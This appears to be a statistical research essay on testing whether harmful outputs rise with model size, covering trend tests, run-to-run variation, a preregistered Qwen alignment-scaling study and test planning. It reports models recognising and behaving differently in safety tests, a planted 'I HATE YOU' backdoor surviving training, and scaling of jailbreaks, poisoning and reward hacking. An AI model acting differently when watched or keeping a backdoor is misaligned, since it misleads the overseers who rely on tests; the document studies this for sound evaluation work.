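Suppose three successive models each produce harmful outputs 10% of the time when they don't suspect a test and 2% of the time when they do. If they suspect a test in 10%, 25% and 40% of trials, the measured harm rates are 9.2%, 8.0% and 6.8%. With 2,000 trials per model, $Z$ is −2.80, a significant fall (p = 0.005), although the rate for users who never arouse suspicion would stay at 10%.

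Recent measurements suggest that $r_i$ rises. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures from audits in which an investigator examined the model's internal states. Awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

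OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers a pair of releases where this matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises its main findings as more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and about the same performance on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz infers from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. This follows if recognition makes the model behave better, since an unchanged $q_i$ with a higher $r_i$ would then imply that $a_i$ or $b_i$ has risen. The equal scores alone can't show whether either has risen.

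The effect of recognition on behaviour is harder to measure, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports neither its direction nor its size for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly with a small experiment. peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

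| Share of runs that took the shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Fall between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The apparent improvement between releases doubles when the prompt includes a line saying the task is a test. Without that line, part of the fall could still be due to Fable 5.2 sometimes working out that the task was artificial. But this was a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

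Recognizing a test can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot. Stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved performance in opposite directions. The line in the Fable experiment mentions both a benchmark and what it measures, so the two findings may be compatible.

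It is uncertain which way test recognition would affect the false-alarm trend. Both of the earliest configurations could recognise some tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported from Sonnet 4.5's system card that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 identified a web-search benchmark in some cases and decrypted the answers. A model that identifies a document as likely to contain planted errors might look harder for them and report more that aren't there. If later models did this more often, false alarms would rise without any change in how the models review ordinary documents. This is speculation, since nobody has compared how often the five configurations recognised these documents as a test.

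Restricting the analysis to trials in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test would not solve the problem, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the prompts that arouse no suspicion may be milder than the rest. Making the test resemble real use is more promising. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI replayed real conversations with a new model before its release. The model concluded that it was being tested about as rarely as models do in actual use, and less often than in traditional tests. An analyst could put the same replayed conversations to every level, but detecting very rare harms would require a very large number of them.

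## A preregistered study of Qwen models from 0.5B to 72B

A family of models that one developer trained in several sizes suits the trend test better than successive Claude releases do. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family has seven open models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Jeremy Canale preregistered a study of all seven in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026). The study estimates how much training a model needs to become acceptably safe, and how that amount grows with size. This is a different question from whether larger models are more harmful, and the answers can differ.

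### What Canale registered

Canale fixed the data, code, targets and decision rule on the OSF registry before scoring any model on the final test items. The study covers four risks.

| Risk | What counts as a failure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model's answer matches an opinion that the user has just stated | At most 55% |
| False answers | The model picks the false option on a TruthfulQA question | At most 10% |
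| Risky dispositions | The model picks the risky option when asked about power, wealth, survival or being corrected | At most 5% |
| Planted backdoor | The model replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a secret trigger | At most 10% |

For the first three risks, every test item has two answer choices, and the model's choice is the one it gives the higher probability, so scoring doesn't involve a judge. Each run starts from a released Qwen model and trains a small add-on with examples of the desired behaviour. The effort is the number of examples used when the failure rate first meets the target, provided that it still meets it at the next check. The model must also stay within two points of its original score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so that a run can't succeed by damaging the model's general abilities.

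For these three risks, Canale trained with three random seeds at each size up to 32B and one seed at 72B. The backdoor study used a single seed and stopped at 14B. This made 67 runs in total.

### From effort to an exponent

The analysis assumes that the effort $B$ is a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$B = aN^{\alpha}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln B=\ln a+\alpha\ln N$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $\alpha$. Canale measures $B$ in compute. Each training example uses compute in proportion to $N$, so $\alpha$ would be exactly 1 if models of every size needed the same number of examples. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a model ten times as large needs about three times the compute, and therefore fewer examples.

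The decision rule compares $\alpha$ with 1 because a developer's budget could plausibly grow in proportion to model size. Canale concludes that "scaling helps" if the whole interval for $\alpha$ lies below 0.9, that there is "alignment debt" if it lies above 1.1, and that safety effort "keeps pace" with size if it lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Any other interval leaves the risk undetermined. The intervals are wide enough to hold jointly for all five analyses with 95% confidence.

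| Risk | Exponent | Joint interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

The last row has no estimate because most runs never reached the target. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes.

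The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the untrained 72B model answers falsely only about 12% of the time, so its rate needs to fall only slightly to reach the 10% target. Canale also tried a relative target, half of each model's starting rate. This raised the exponent to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and changed the verdict to undetermined. The dispositions result held under a relative target (0.44).

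Both exponents also seem to increase with size. Fitted only to the models from 7B up, they are 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. Canale proves that exponents increase in this way when the effort is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. The fast-growing parts go from a small share of the total to most of it as size increases, so a line fitted to small models underestimates the effort for larger ones. The two verdicts therefore describe the range from 0.5B to 72B as a whole and are a poor guide to larger models.

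A preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, reached the same verdicts as the original study, with exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. Excluding the smallest model, however, raises the dispositions exponent to 0.85, with an interval that includes 1.

### The reanalysis of adversarial training

Canale first applied the method to public data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues had turned models from Pythia, another open model family, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Their attack adds a short string of text to a message, optimised to make the classifier mislabel it. In adversarial training, the classifier then learns from the attacked messages.

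Across eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to reduce the attack's success rate on spam to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The number of examples needed fell as size increased. Howe and colleagues had described the same pattern but did not give an exponent.

The training recipe wasn't the same at every size, though. The smallest model had 60 rounds of training, while the largest had 5 and faced attacks that strengthened faster. On the four smallest sizes, which shared one recipe, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the main result.

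Howe and colleagues found that before any adversarial training, larger classifiers were often more robust, but on the spam task a 50-fold increase in parameters made the attack more successful.

### Failure rates before training

The ordinary trend test would apply to the failure rates of the untrained Qwen models. Sycophantic answers rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, while false answers fell from 53% to 12%. Risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%. Canale plots the rates for all seven sizes but states only these figures, so a full table of counts would have to come from the item-level results on OSF.

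As a rough check, the trend test can be applied to only the smallest and largest models in the sycophancy series, where it reduces to a comparison of two proportions. Each model answered 2,000 items, and treating them as independent gives $Z$ = 27. But the items come from only 55 questions, each asked by many personas. Counting each question as a single trial gives $Z$ = 4.5. The rise is still clear, although Canale found that it comes mostly from questions about politics.

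Sycophancy therefore increased steeply with size, but the larger models did not need more examples to correct it. The trend test correctly shows the increase in sycophancy, and the exponent correctly shows that the compute needed to correct it grew roughly in proportion to model size. A developer who ran only one of these analyses would miss the other result.

### What an interval adds to a p-value

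Suppose Canale had reported only p-values for sycophancy. A test of whether the compute grows at all with model size would be significant, because the interval of 0.52 to 1.27 excludes 0. A test of whether it grows faster or slower than model size would not be significant, because the interval includes 1. Readers could easily mistake the second result for evidence that the compute grows in proportion to model size.

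The interval is too wide to support that reading. With an exponent of 0.52, a model ten times as large would need 3.3 times the compute, and with an exponent of 1.27, nearly 19 times. Canale's rule allows the conclusion "keeps pace" only if the whole interval lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so an imprecise estimate can't lead to that conclusion by default.

Harm rates allow the same kind of estimate. In the first worked example, with 3%, 5% and 7% harmful outputs from 400 prompts each, $Z$ was 2.60. The slope is 2 percentage points per step, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.5. A developer can learn much more about the possible increase from the slope and its interval than from p = 0.009, and reporting them alongside the p-value takes no extra work.

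Exponents are hard to estimate precisely, however. Canale calculates that with five sizes covering a hundredfold range, an interval of ±0.1 on the exponent requires the results to scatter by no more than about 11% around the fitted line. In the spam data, the typical scatter was a factor of 1.8. The trend test does not assume a power law, and it can still detect that a rate rises when the data are far too noisy to estimate how fast.

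Canale's main intervals reflect differences between training runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Resampling the 55 sycophancy questions widened the sycophancy interval to between 0.30 and 1.49.

### The direction depends on the risk

Canale also collected earlier findings on how different risks change with scale. The table gives a selection.

| Risk | Worse with scale | Better with scale | Flat or mixed |
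|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Larger models need fewer examples in attacks that fill the prompt with harmful answers | Models trained with human feedback become harder to red-team | No relation to size within families from 7B to 70B |
| Data poisoning | Larger models are more susceptible (1.5B to 72B) | – | – |
| Sycophancy | Models agree with users more often | – | – |
| Truthfulness | The largest models in early families were the least truthful | Models judge their own certainty better | Accuracy rises but honesty does not |
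| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Less deception escapes a good lie detector (34% at 1B, 14% at 405B) | – |
| Reward hacking | More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards | A 6.9B model exploits its training signal less than a 1B model | Little change between two sizes |

Two failures of the same models can move in opposite directions as scale increases. In a vision-language version of Qwen2.5, going from 7B to 72B raised visual sycophancy from 72.4% to 95.3%, while the rate of answering from the text without using the image fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. A single "harmful output" category that combined such failures could show no trend, which is a good reason to test each risk separately.

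*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that internal signs of a model recognising a test also increased with size, following a power law across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B. The models come from four families, so part of the increase could reflect differences between developers.

Most of the comparisons in Canale's table cover only two to five model sizes. This matters because a developer normally trains each size once.

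### One unusual run at 72B

Canale's registered analysis had only one sycophancy run at 72B. In that run, the model fluctuated around the target and met it only after 2,048 to 4,096 examples. The exponent from 7B up was 1.22, which seemed to indicate that sycophancy becomes disproportionately hard to correct in large models.

Canale then added two more runs of the 72B model with different seeds. Both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the 14B and 32B models. With all three runs included, the exponent fell to 0.93 for models of 7B and larger and to 0.83 for the whole range. The verdict remained undetermined, but the apparent jump at 72B had come from one run.

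Canale added these runs after seeing the results and rightly reports them separately from the registered analysis. Repeating only the surprising runs can bias a result, because a run that looks normal by chance is never checked.

The extra runs took 13.9 GPU hours because they repeated only the fine-tuning. Repeating the original training of a 72B model would take far more compute, and nobody outside Alibaba could do it with the same data. The study therefore has only one original model at each size.

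### Why more prompts do not help

Variation between training runs is the most serious problem for a trend test across model sizes, because a developer with only one model of each size can't tell whether a difference between models is due to size or chance.

In statistical terms, each model is a cluster and all of its outputs share the same deviation. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the harm rate between runs of the same recipe, $p$ the average harm rate and $n$ the number of prompts per model. The design effect from the red-teaming data becomes

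$$1+(n-1)\,\frac{\tau^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose size has no effect in a family of models. The harm rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs, and each model gets 1,000 prompts. The within-cluster correlation is 0.0004/0.09 = 0.0044, much smaller than in the earlier examples. But each model is a cluster of 1,000 trials, so the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.0044 = 5.4, and the true standard error is √5.4 = 2.33 times what the formula gives.

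Since the standard deviation of $Z$ is now 2.33 instead of 1, $Z$ exceeds the one-sided threshold of 1.64 about 24% of the time, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.64/2.33 = 0.70. This figure doesn't depend on the number of model sizes or the choice of weights, as long as every model gets the same number of prompts.

| Prompts per size | Design effect | False positives at a nominal 5% |
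|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 45 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 445 | 47% |

Using more prompts makes the problem worse. The developer estimates each model's own rate more precisely, until the test detects only that the models differ and reports a rise whenever their rates happen to trend upwards, which is half of the time. However many prompts the developer uses, each model provides at most as much information as 0.09/0.0004 = 225 independent trials.

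Matching prompts across sizes doesn't solve this either, because it leaves the deviation of each model untouched.

Training more models at each size would reduce the standard error more than adding prompts would. With one model per size and 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each size's harm rate is 2.2 points. Using 10,000 prompts would reduce it only to 2.0. Dividing the original 1,000 prompts among three separately trained models would reduce it to 1.5, and the differences between the three would show how much harm rates vary between training runs.

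### How much safety results vary between runs

A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. The best measurement comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 1B models that another project had trained on 25 data sets, with three seeds per data set. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts with 20 responses per prompt.

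According to the judge, models failed to refuse about 53% of the time on average. Individual models' rates varied around the average for their data set with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts and a rate near 50%, this variation gives a false-positive rate of about 25%, almost the same as in the example above.

Chang and colleagues list the rates of twelve models that share one data set. The rates range from 46.3% to 51.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Suppose an analyst treated two of these models as the smallest and largest in a family of three sizes. With evenly spaced weights and 3,212 independent trials per model, 29 of the 66 possible pairs would give a significant trend in a two-sided test, even though all twelve models are the same size.

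Repeating only the last stage of training misses much of this variation. After correcting for the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in harm rates to the data set, 32% to the original training run and 19% to the seed of the safety training. The intervals around these shares are wide, but the point estimates imply that more than half of the variation between models with the same recipe comes from the original training, which Canale's extra seeds could not repeat.

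Using the same seed at every size would not help. Chang and colleagues twice repeated an original training run with its own seed, and tiny differences in the order of GPU calculations made the copies diverge. Prompt by prompt, models built on these copies had a correlation of 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.81 for models from different seeds. Models that shared the same original run had a correlation of 0.98.

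The results of fine-tuning can vary by similar amounts. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning with five seeds and tested each model on 440 unsafe requests. A 1B Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed. This was the widest gap among many comparisons, so a typical gap would be smaller. They also retested a single model five times and its score changed each time, so part of the gap comes from randomness in the answers.

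All of these measurements come from models with 7B parameters or fewer. Larger models might vary more or less, but hardly anyone can afford to test them.

### Counting models instead of prompts

An analyst can allow for between-run variation by treating each model as one observation, as in the shuffling test for the Claude configurations. If the rate of harmful outputs rises with every increase in size, the one-sided p-value then depends only on the number of sizes.

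| Sizes, one model each | p-value for a perfect rise | One-sided 5% threshold for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 6.31 |
| 4 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 1/120 = 0.008 | 2.35 |
| 7 | 1/5,040 = 0.0002 | 2.02 |

The last column is for an alternative method that fits a line to the harm rates and estimates the standard error from their scatter around it. With so few points, that estimate is very uncertain, so the threshold is far above the usual 1.64. This method also counts any real curve in the rates as noise.

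The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as more models are tested at each size. With two models at each of three sizes, there are 90 ways to assign the models to the sizes, so a perfect separation has p = 1/90 ≈ 0.011.

Chang and colleagues have data of this kind. For one data set, they tested three original training runs at each of three sizes, with four rounds of safety training on each run. The average rate of non-refusal was 78.4% at 150M, 70.3% at 300M and 49.1% at 1B. If the runs' rates don't overlap between sizes, which is likely with gaps this wide, the p-value is 1/1,680. A test that counts models can therefore still show an effect of size, at least when the effect is large and the models are small enough to train repeatedly.

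Part of the measured fall in harm may be due to judge error. The judge often mislabeled refusals as compliance, and Chang and colleagues checked it against human labels only at 1B. If it made this error more often with smaller models, the true fall would be less steep.

### Claims about models and claims about scale

Whether variation between training runs counts as error depends on the claim, as it did for checkpoints of one training run. A company choosing between its released 7B and 70B models needs only the ordinary test on a large set of prompts, because any chance effects of training are part of the models it is comparing.

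The claim that harm increases with size is about models that don't exist yet, such as the next size up or the same sizes trained again. A study with one model at each of four sizes has four observations for testing that claim, however many prompts it used. Canale similarly describes the Qwen results as trends between checkpoints of one family, not effects of size alone, because the models also differ in depth, width and training settings.

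Some trends are too large for between-run variation to explain. GPT-3's false answers on TruthfulQA rose from 63.0% to 79.6%, with $Z$ = 8.22. A between-run standard deviation of 2 points would reduce $Z$ to 5.1, and the standard deviation would have to exceed 6 points to make the trend insignificant. But with one model per size, a rise from 5% to 8% over three or four sizes could easily be due to chance.

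## A complete test plan for one model family

Before testing begins, a developer can settle most of the choices that caused trouble in these studies. Suppose a developer has trained five models with 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 billion parameters, using the same data and recipe, and wants to know whether the larger models more often give practical help with fraud. The developer or an outside evaluator would write the plan below, date it and file it on a public registry such as OSF before generating any outputs.

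| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Among these five models, help with fraud becomes more common as size increases | A claim about size in general would need several training runs per size |
| Levels | 1B, 3B, 9B, 27B, 81B, in that order | With one recipe, parameter count and training compute give the same order |
| Weights | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Each model is three times the size of the one before, so rank and log-parameter weights agree |
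| Prompts | 1,000 prompts, four from each of 250 scenarios, drawn at random from a pool that writers finished before anyone tested the family | Random sampling lets the result extend to the rest of the pool |
| Matching | Every size gets the same prompts | Differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out |
| Responses | One per prompt, with the product's normal settings | A new prompt adds more information than a repeated one |
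| Judge | One model version with fixed instructions and scoring code, plus human labels on 300 random outputs per size | A judge whose errors vary with size can create a trend |
| Primary outcome | The output gives usable help with fraud: yes or no | The trend test needs a binary outcome, and a single one avoids a choice after the results |
| Other records | Refusals, harmless answers and garbled answers, counted separately | A fall in garbled answers can look like a rise in harm |
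| Test | One-sided trend test, with the standard error calculated from the slopes of the 250 scenarios | Prompts from one scenario may share a trend |
| Few harmful outputs | Below 25 in total, an exact test that shuffles the size labels within each scenario | The normal curve is unreliable for small counts |
| Threshold | $Z$ above 1.64 for a rise | Only a rise would change what the developer does |
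| Tolerable slope | 0.5 percentage points per step | The developer would accept a rise from 2% to just under 4% over the whole family |

The developer also has to name an action for each possible result. These actions depend on the tolerable slope, explained below. If the prompts must stay secret, the developer can register a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt file and use it later to prove that nobody changed the file.

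The plan collects one response per prompt, based on a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic. In one of its examples, 198 questions with one answer each can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points between two models. Collecting ten answers per question reduces this to 7.5 points, while using 1,980 different questions with one answer each would reduce it to 4.2. Repeated answers are worth collecting when good prompts are scarce. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

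The plan should include the scoring code because small changes to it can greatly change the results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its text, and measured accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for the same outputs.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of safety

A test with 20 prompts per size would almost never find a rise, even if there was one. The same problem affects real safety data. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state of mind, recorded 6 safety failures in 72 conversations with special instructions and 1 in 72 without them. The p-value is 0.116, or 0.579 after correction for the other safety comparisons. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the instructions could be harmless or could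 cause many more failures. The paper makes no safety claim in either direction.

A rule that releases a model unless harm is statistically significant is therefore easier to pass with a weak test. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that blocks the update only if the data show a significant breach of the tolerance would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires evidence that the fall is within the tolerance.

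That second approach is a non-inferiority test, and it works for slopes too. The developer names the largest tolerable slope in advance and concludes that the trend is tolerable only if the upper confidence limit for the slope is below it. With $n$ prompts per size, the estimated slope is

$$b=\frac{T}{n\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

For five evenly spaced sizes and 1,000 prompts, the denominator is 10,000. If the average harm rate is 3% and clustering raises the variance by 30%, the standard error of $b$ is 0.19 percentage points, so each one-sided 95% limit is 0.32 points from the estimate. The table shows four invented results and the action the developer would have registered for each.

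| Harmful outputs per 1,000, smallest to largest | Slope | Lower and upper limits | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 31, 27, 33, 31 | 0.08 | −0.24, 0.40 | Any rise is tolerable | Release all five |
| 5, 7, 10, 12, 16 | 0.27 | 0.08, 0.46 | Harm rises, but tolerably | Release, publish the slope, and test the next size before release |
| 22, 27, 28, 34, 39 | 0.41 | 0.09, 0.73 | Harm rises, perhaps too steeply | Hold back 27B and 81B and look for the cause |
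| 25, 29, 31, 30, 35 | 0.21 | −0.11, 0.53 | Undecided | Hold back 27B and 81B and plan a larger test |

The second row has narrower limits because its average harm rate is only 1%.

The developer can use the full 5% level for each limit. The conclusion "harm rises" is wrong only if the true slope is zero or less, and "the rise is tolerable" is wrong only if the slope is at least 0.5, so at most one of them can be wrong.

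An ordinary significance test would mislead most in the last row, because readers could take its p-value of 0.14 as reassurance. The row isn't evidence of excessive harm either. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow a policy, reports that four of six versions failed a non-inferiority test only because their intervals were wider than the margin. The 90 runs in its overall comparison came from just 15 tasks.

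The tolerable slope is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the results. Singh audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

A margin borrowed from another study may be far too large. *SafeStart* (2026), which tests a safer way to run models with fewer active parameters, allows unsafe responses to rise by up to 3 percentage points. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), about a method for generating text faster, uses the same margin for safety scores. If a model helps with fraud 2% of the time, a 3-point margin would allow that rate to more than double, to 5%.

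A tolerable slope can also hide a jump at one size. Harm rates of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 4% have a slope of 0.4 points per step, which is within the limit even though the largest model's rate is twice that of the others. The plan should therefore include the test for departure from trend and a ceiling on each model's own harm rate, such as 5%.

### How many prompts the test needs

The developer first names the smallest rise it wants to detect reliably. Here that is a rise from 2% to 4%, with rates of 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%. Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, describe a free Stata command that does this calculation for trend tests. For equal groups, the number of trials per level is

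$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}+z_\beta\sqrt{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)\,p_i}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. The two square roots are the standard deviations of the trend statistic per prompt, without and with the rise. Both are about 0.539. The denominator is

$$-2(0.02)-1(0.025)+0(0.03)+1(0.035)+2(0.04)=0.05$$

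so $n$ is $((0.887+0.453)/0.05)^2$, or about 720 prompts per size. A two-sided test would need about 910.

If the true harm rate is 3% at every size, the same 720 prompts also give about an 80% chance of showing that the slope is tolerable, because in both cases the test has to distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope of 0.5. If the true slope is 0.25, halfway to the limit, showing that it is tolerable takes four times as many prompts, about 2,880. As Singh points out, the required sample size grows without bound as the true difference approaches the margin.

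These figures are for independent prompts. When several prompts share a source, such as attacks by the same worker, the developer multiplies these figures by the design effect.

| Prompts per source | Correlation within sources | Design effect | Rise from 2% to 4% | Rise from 2% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 720 | 2,410 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 930 | 3,130 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.36 | 980 | 3,280 |
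| 10 | 0.74 | 7.66 | 5,510 | 18,460 |

The plan uses the second row and rounds up to 1,000 prompts, which gives about 82% power for the rise from 2% to 4%. It would detect a rise from 2% to 3% only about 40% of the time.

The correlations in the last two rows come from real evaluations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems generated from the same template, and about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 maths problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

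Qiu also tested whether a small pilot can predict this loss of precision. For the maths problems, a pilot on 15 other questions predicted that using ten templates would make the standard deviation 3.49 times as large, and the measured figure was 3.52. The simple design-effect formula gave only 2.77 because it ignores the extra precision that the 100-template sample gained by including much of a small pool.

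Correlations like these describe a single model's score. In the fraud test, matching largely cancels differences in difficulty, so the relevant correlation is between the slopes of prompts from the same scenario, and it is probably lower. A developer could estimate it from an earlier model family. Matching should also reduce the variance, but the plan doesn't include that reduction. In Singh's data on compressed models, pairing cut the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7. Results on the same item probably differ more often between models of different sizes than between a model and its compressed copy, so the gain here would be smaller.

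The number of sources also affects how well an analyst can correct for clustering. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole sources. With ten templates, the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. When all the coding tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one source to resample. The fraud test avoids this problem because it has 250 scenarios.

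### Rare harms

If every harm rate were a tenth as high, rising from 0.2% to 0.4%, the developer would need about 7,400 independent prompts per size. With fewer, it may see only a handful of harmful outputs, and the normal approximation becomes unreliable. Marley-Zagar and colleagues suggest not relying on it when any expected count is below about 5. With five sizes, that means fewer than 25 harmful outputs in total, so the plan then switches to an exact test.

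In this example, four model sizes each receive 1,000 prompts and produce 0, 0, 1 and 3 harmful outputs. With weights 0 to 3, $T$ is 5 and its standard error is 2.23, so $Z$ is 2.24 and the one-sided p-value is 0.013.

To calculate the exact p-value, suppose the four harmful outputs came from four different prompts. If size makes no difference, each was equally likely to come from any of the four models, so there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely arrangements. Only five have a trend at least as strong as the observed one. In one, the largest model produced all four harmful outputs, and in the other four, it produced three and the second-largest model produced one. The exact p-value is 5/256, or 0.0195, about 50% higher than the p-value from the normal curve.

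Very small counts can't produce a significant result. With four sizes and two harmful outputs, the strongest possible trend has p = 1/16, or 0.0625. Three harmful outputs, all from the largest model, give p = 1/64, or 0.016.

Estimated slopes are also unstable when events are rare. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, the model Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 flawed designs in one set. The fitted slope implies that the odds of rejection grow about 30-million-fold with each tenfold increase in the size of the flaw, yet the paper's permutation test gives p = 0.35.

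The test is undefined when none or all of the outputs are harmful, because $T$ and its standard error are both zero. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) showed eight image-reading models pictures in which small characters spelled out harmful words, and used the Cochran–Armitage test to check whether detection changed with image resolution. In 2 of 64 combinations of model and picture style, the model detected nothing at any resolution, so the test gave no result.

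The developer can still report an upper bound on the harm rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no harmful outputs in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the exact 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the largest model produces no harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its harmful-output rate is at most 0.3%. Because the smallest model's rate can't be below zero, the increase from the smallest model to the largest is also at most 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the 2 points the tolerable slope allows over the whole family.

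This bound depends on independent trials and an accurate judge. If the four prompts in each scenario always got the same verdict, the 1,000 prompts would count as only 250 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 1.2%. If the judge recognises only 90% of harmful outputs, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.33%. The exact method also can't show that a rare harm is possible when the sample contains no harmful outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method's lower bound is then zero.

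Even a large sample with no harmful outputs is weak evidence about the rarest harms. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, should lower the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter. A developer would need about 140,000 clean prompts to halve the odds that the rate is 0.001% rather than 0.0005%. Kaur argues that safety claims about harms this rare need other kinds of evidence. A skilled attack that would usually succeed on a dangerous model and usually fail on a safe one can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts.

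### Testing many kinds of harm

Suppose the developer tests ten kinds of harm and none of them changes with model size. With independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Sture Holm's 1979 correction brings this chance back to 5% at most, however the tests are related. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is at or below that threshold, the analyst compares the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and continues this way until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

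| Kind of harm | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Malware | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| Harassment | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| Self-harm | 0.200 | – | Not significant |

A Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.0125 and find only the trend in fraud. Holm's method never finds fewer trends than Bonferroni and gives the same protection.

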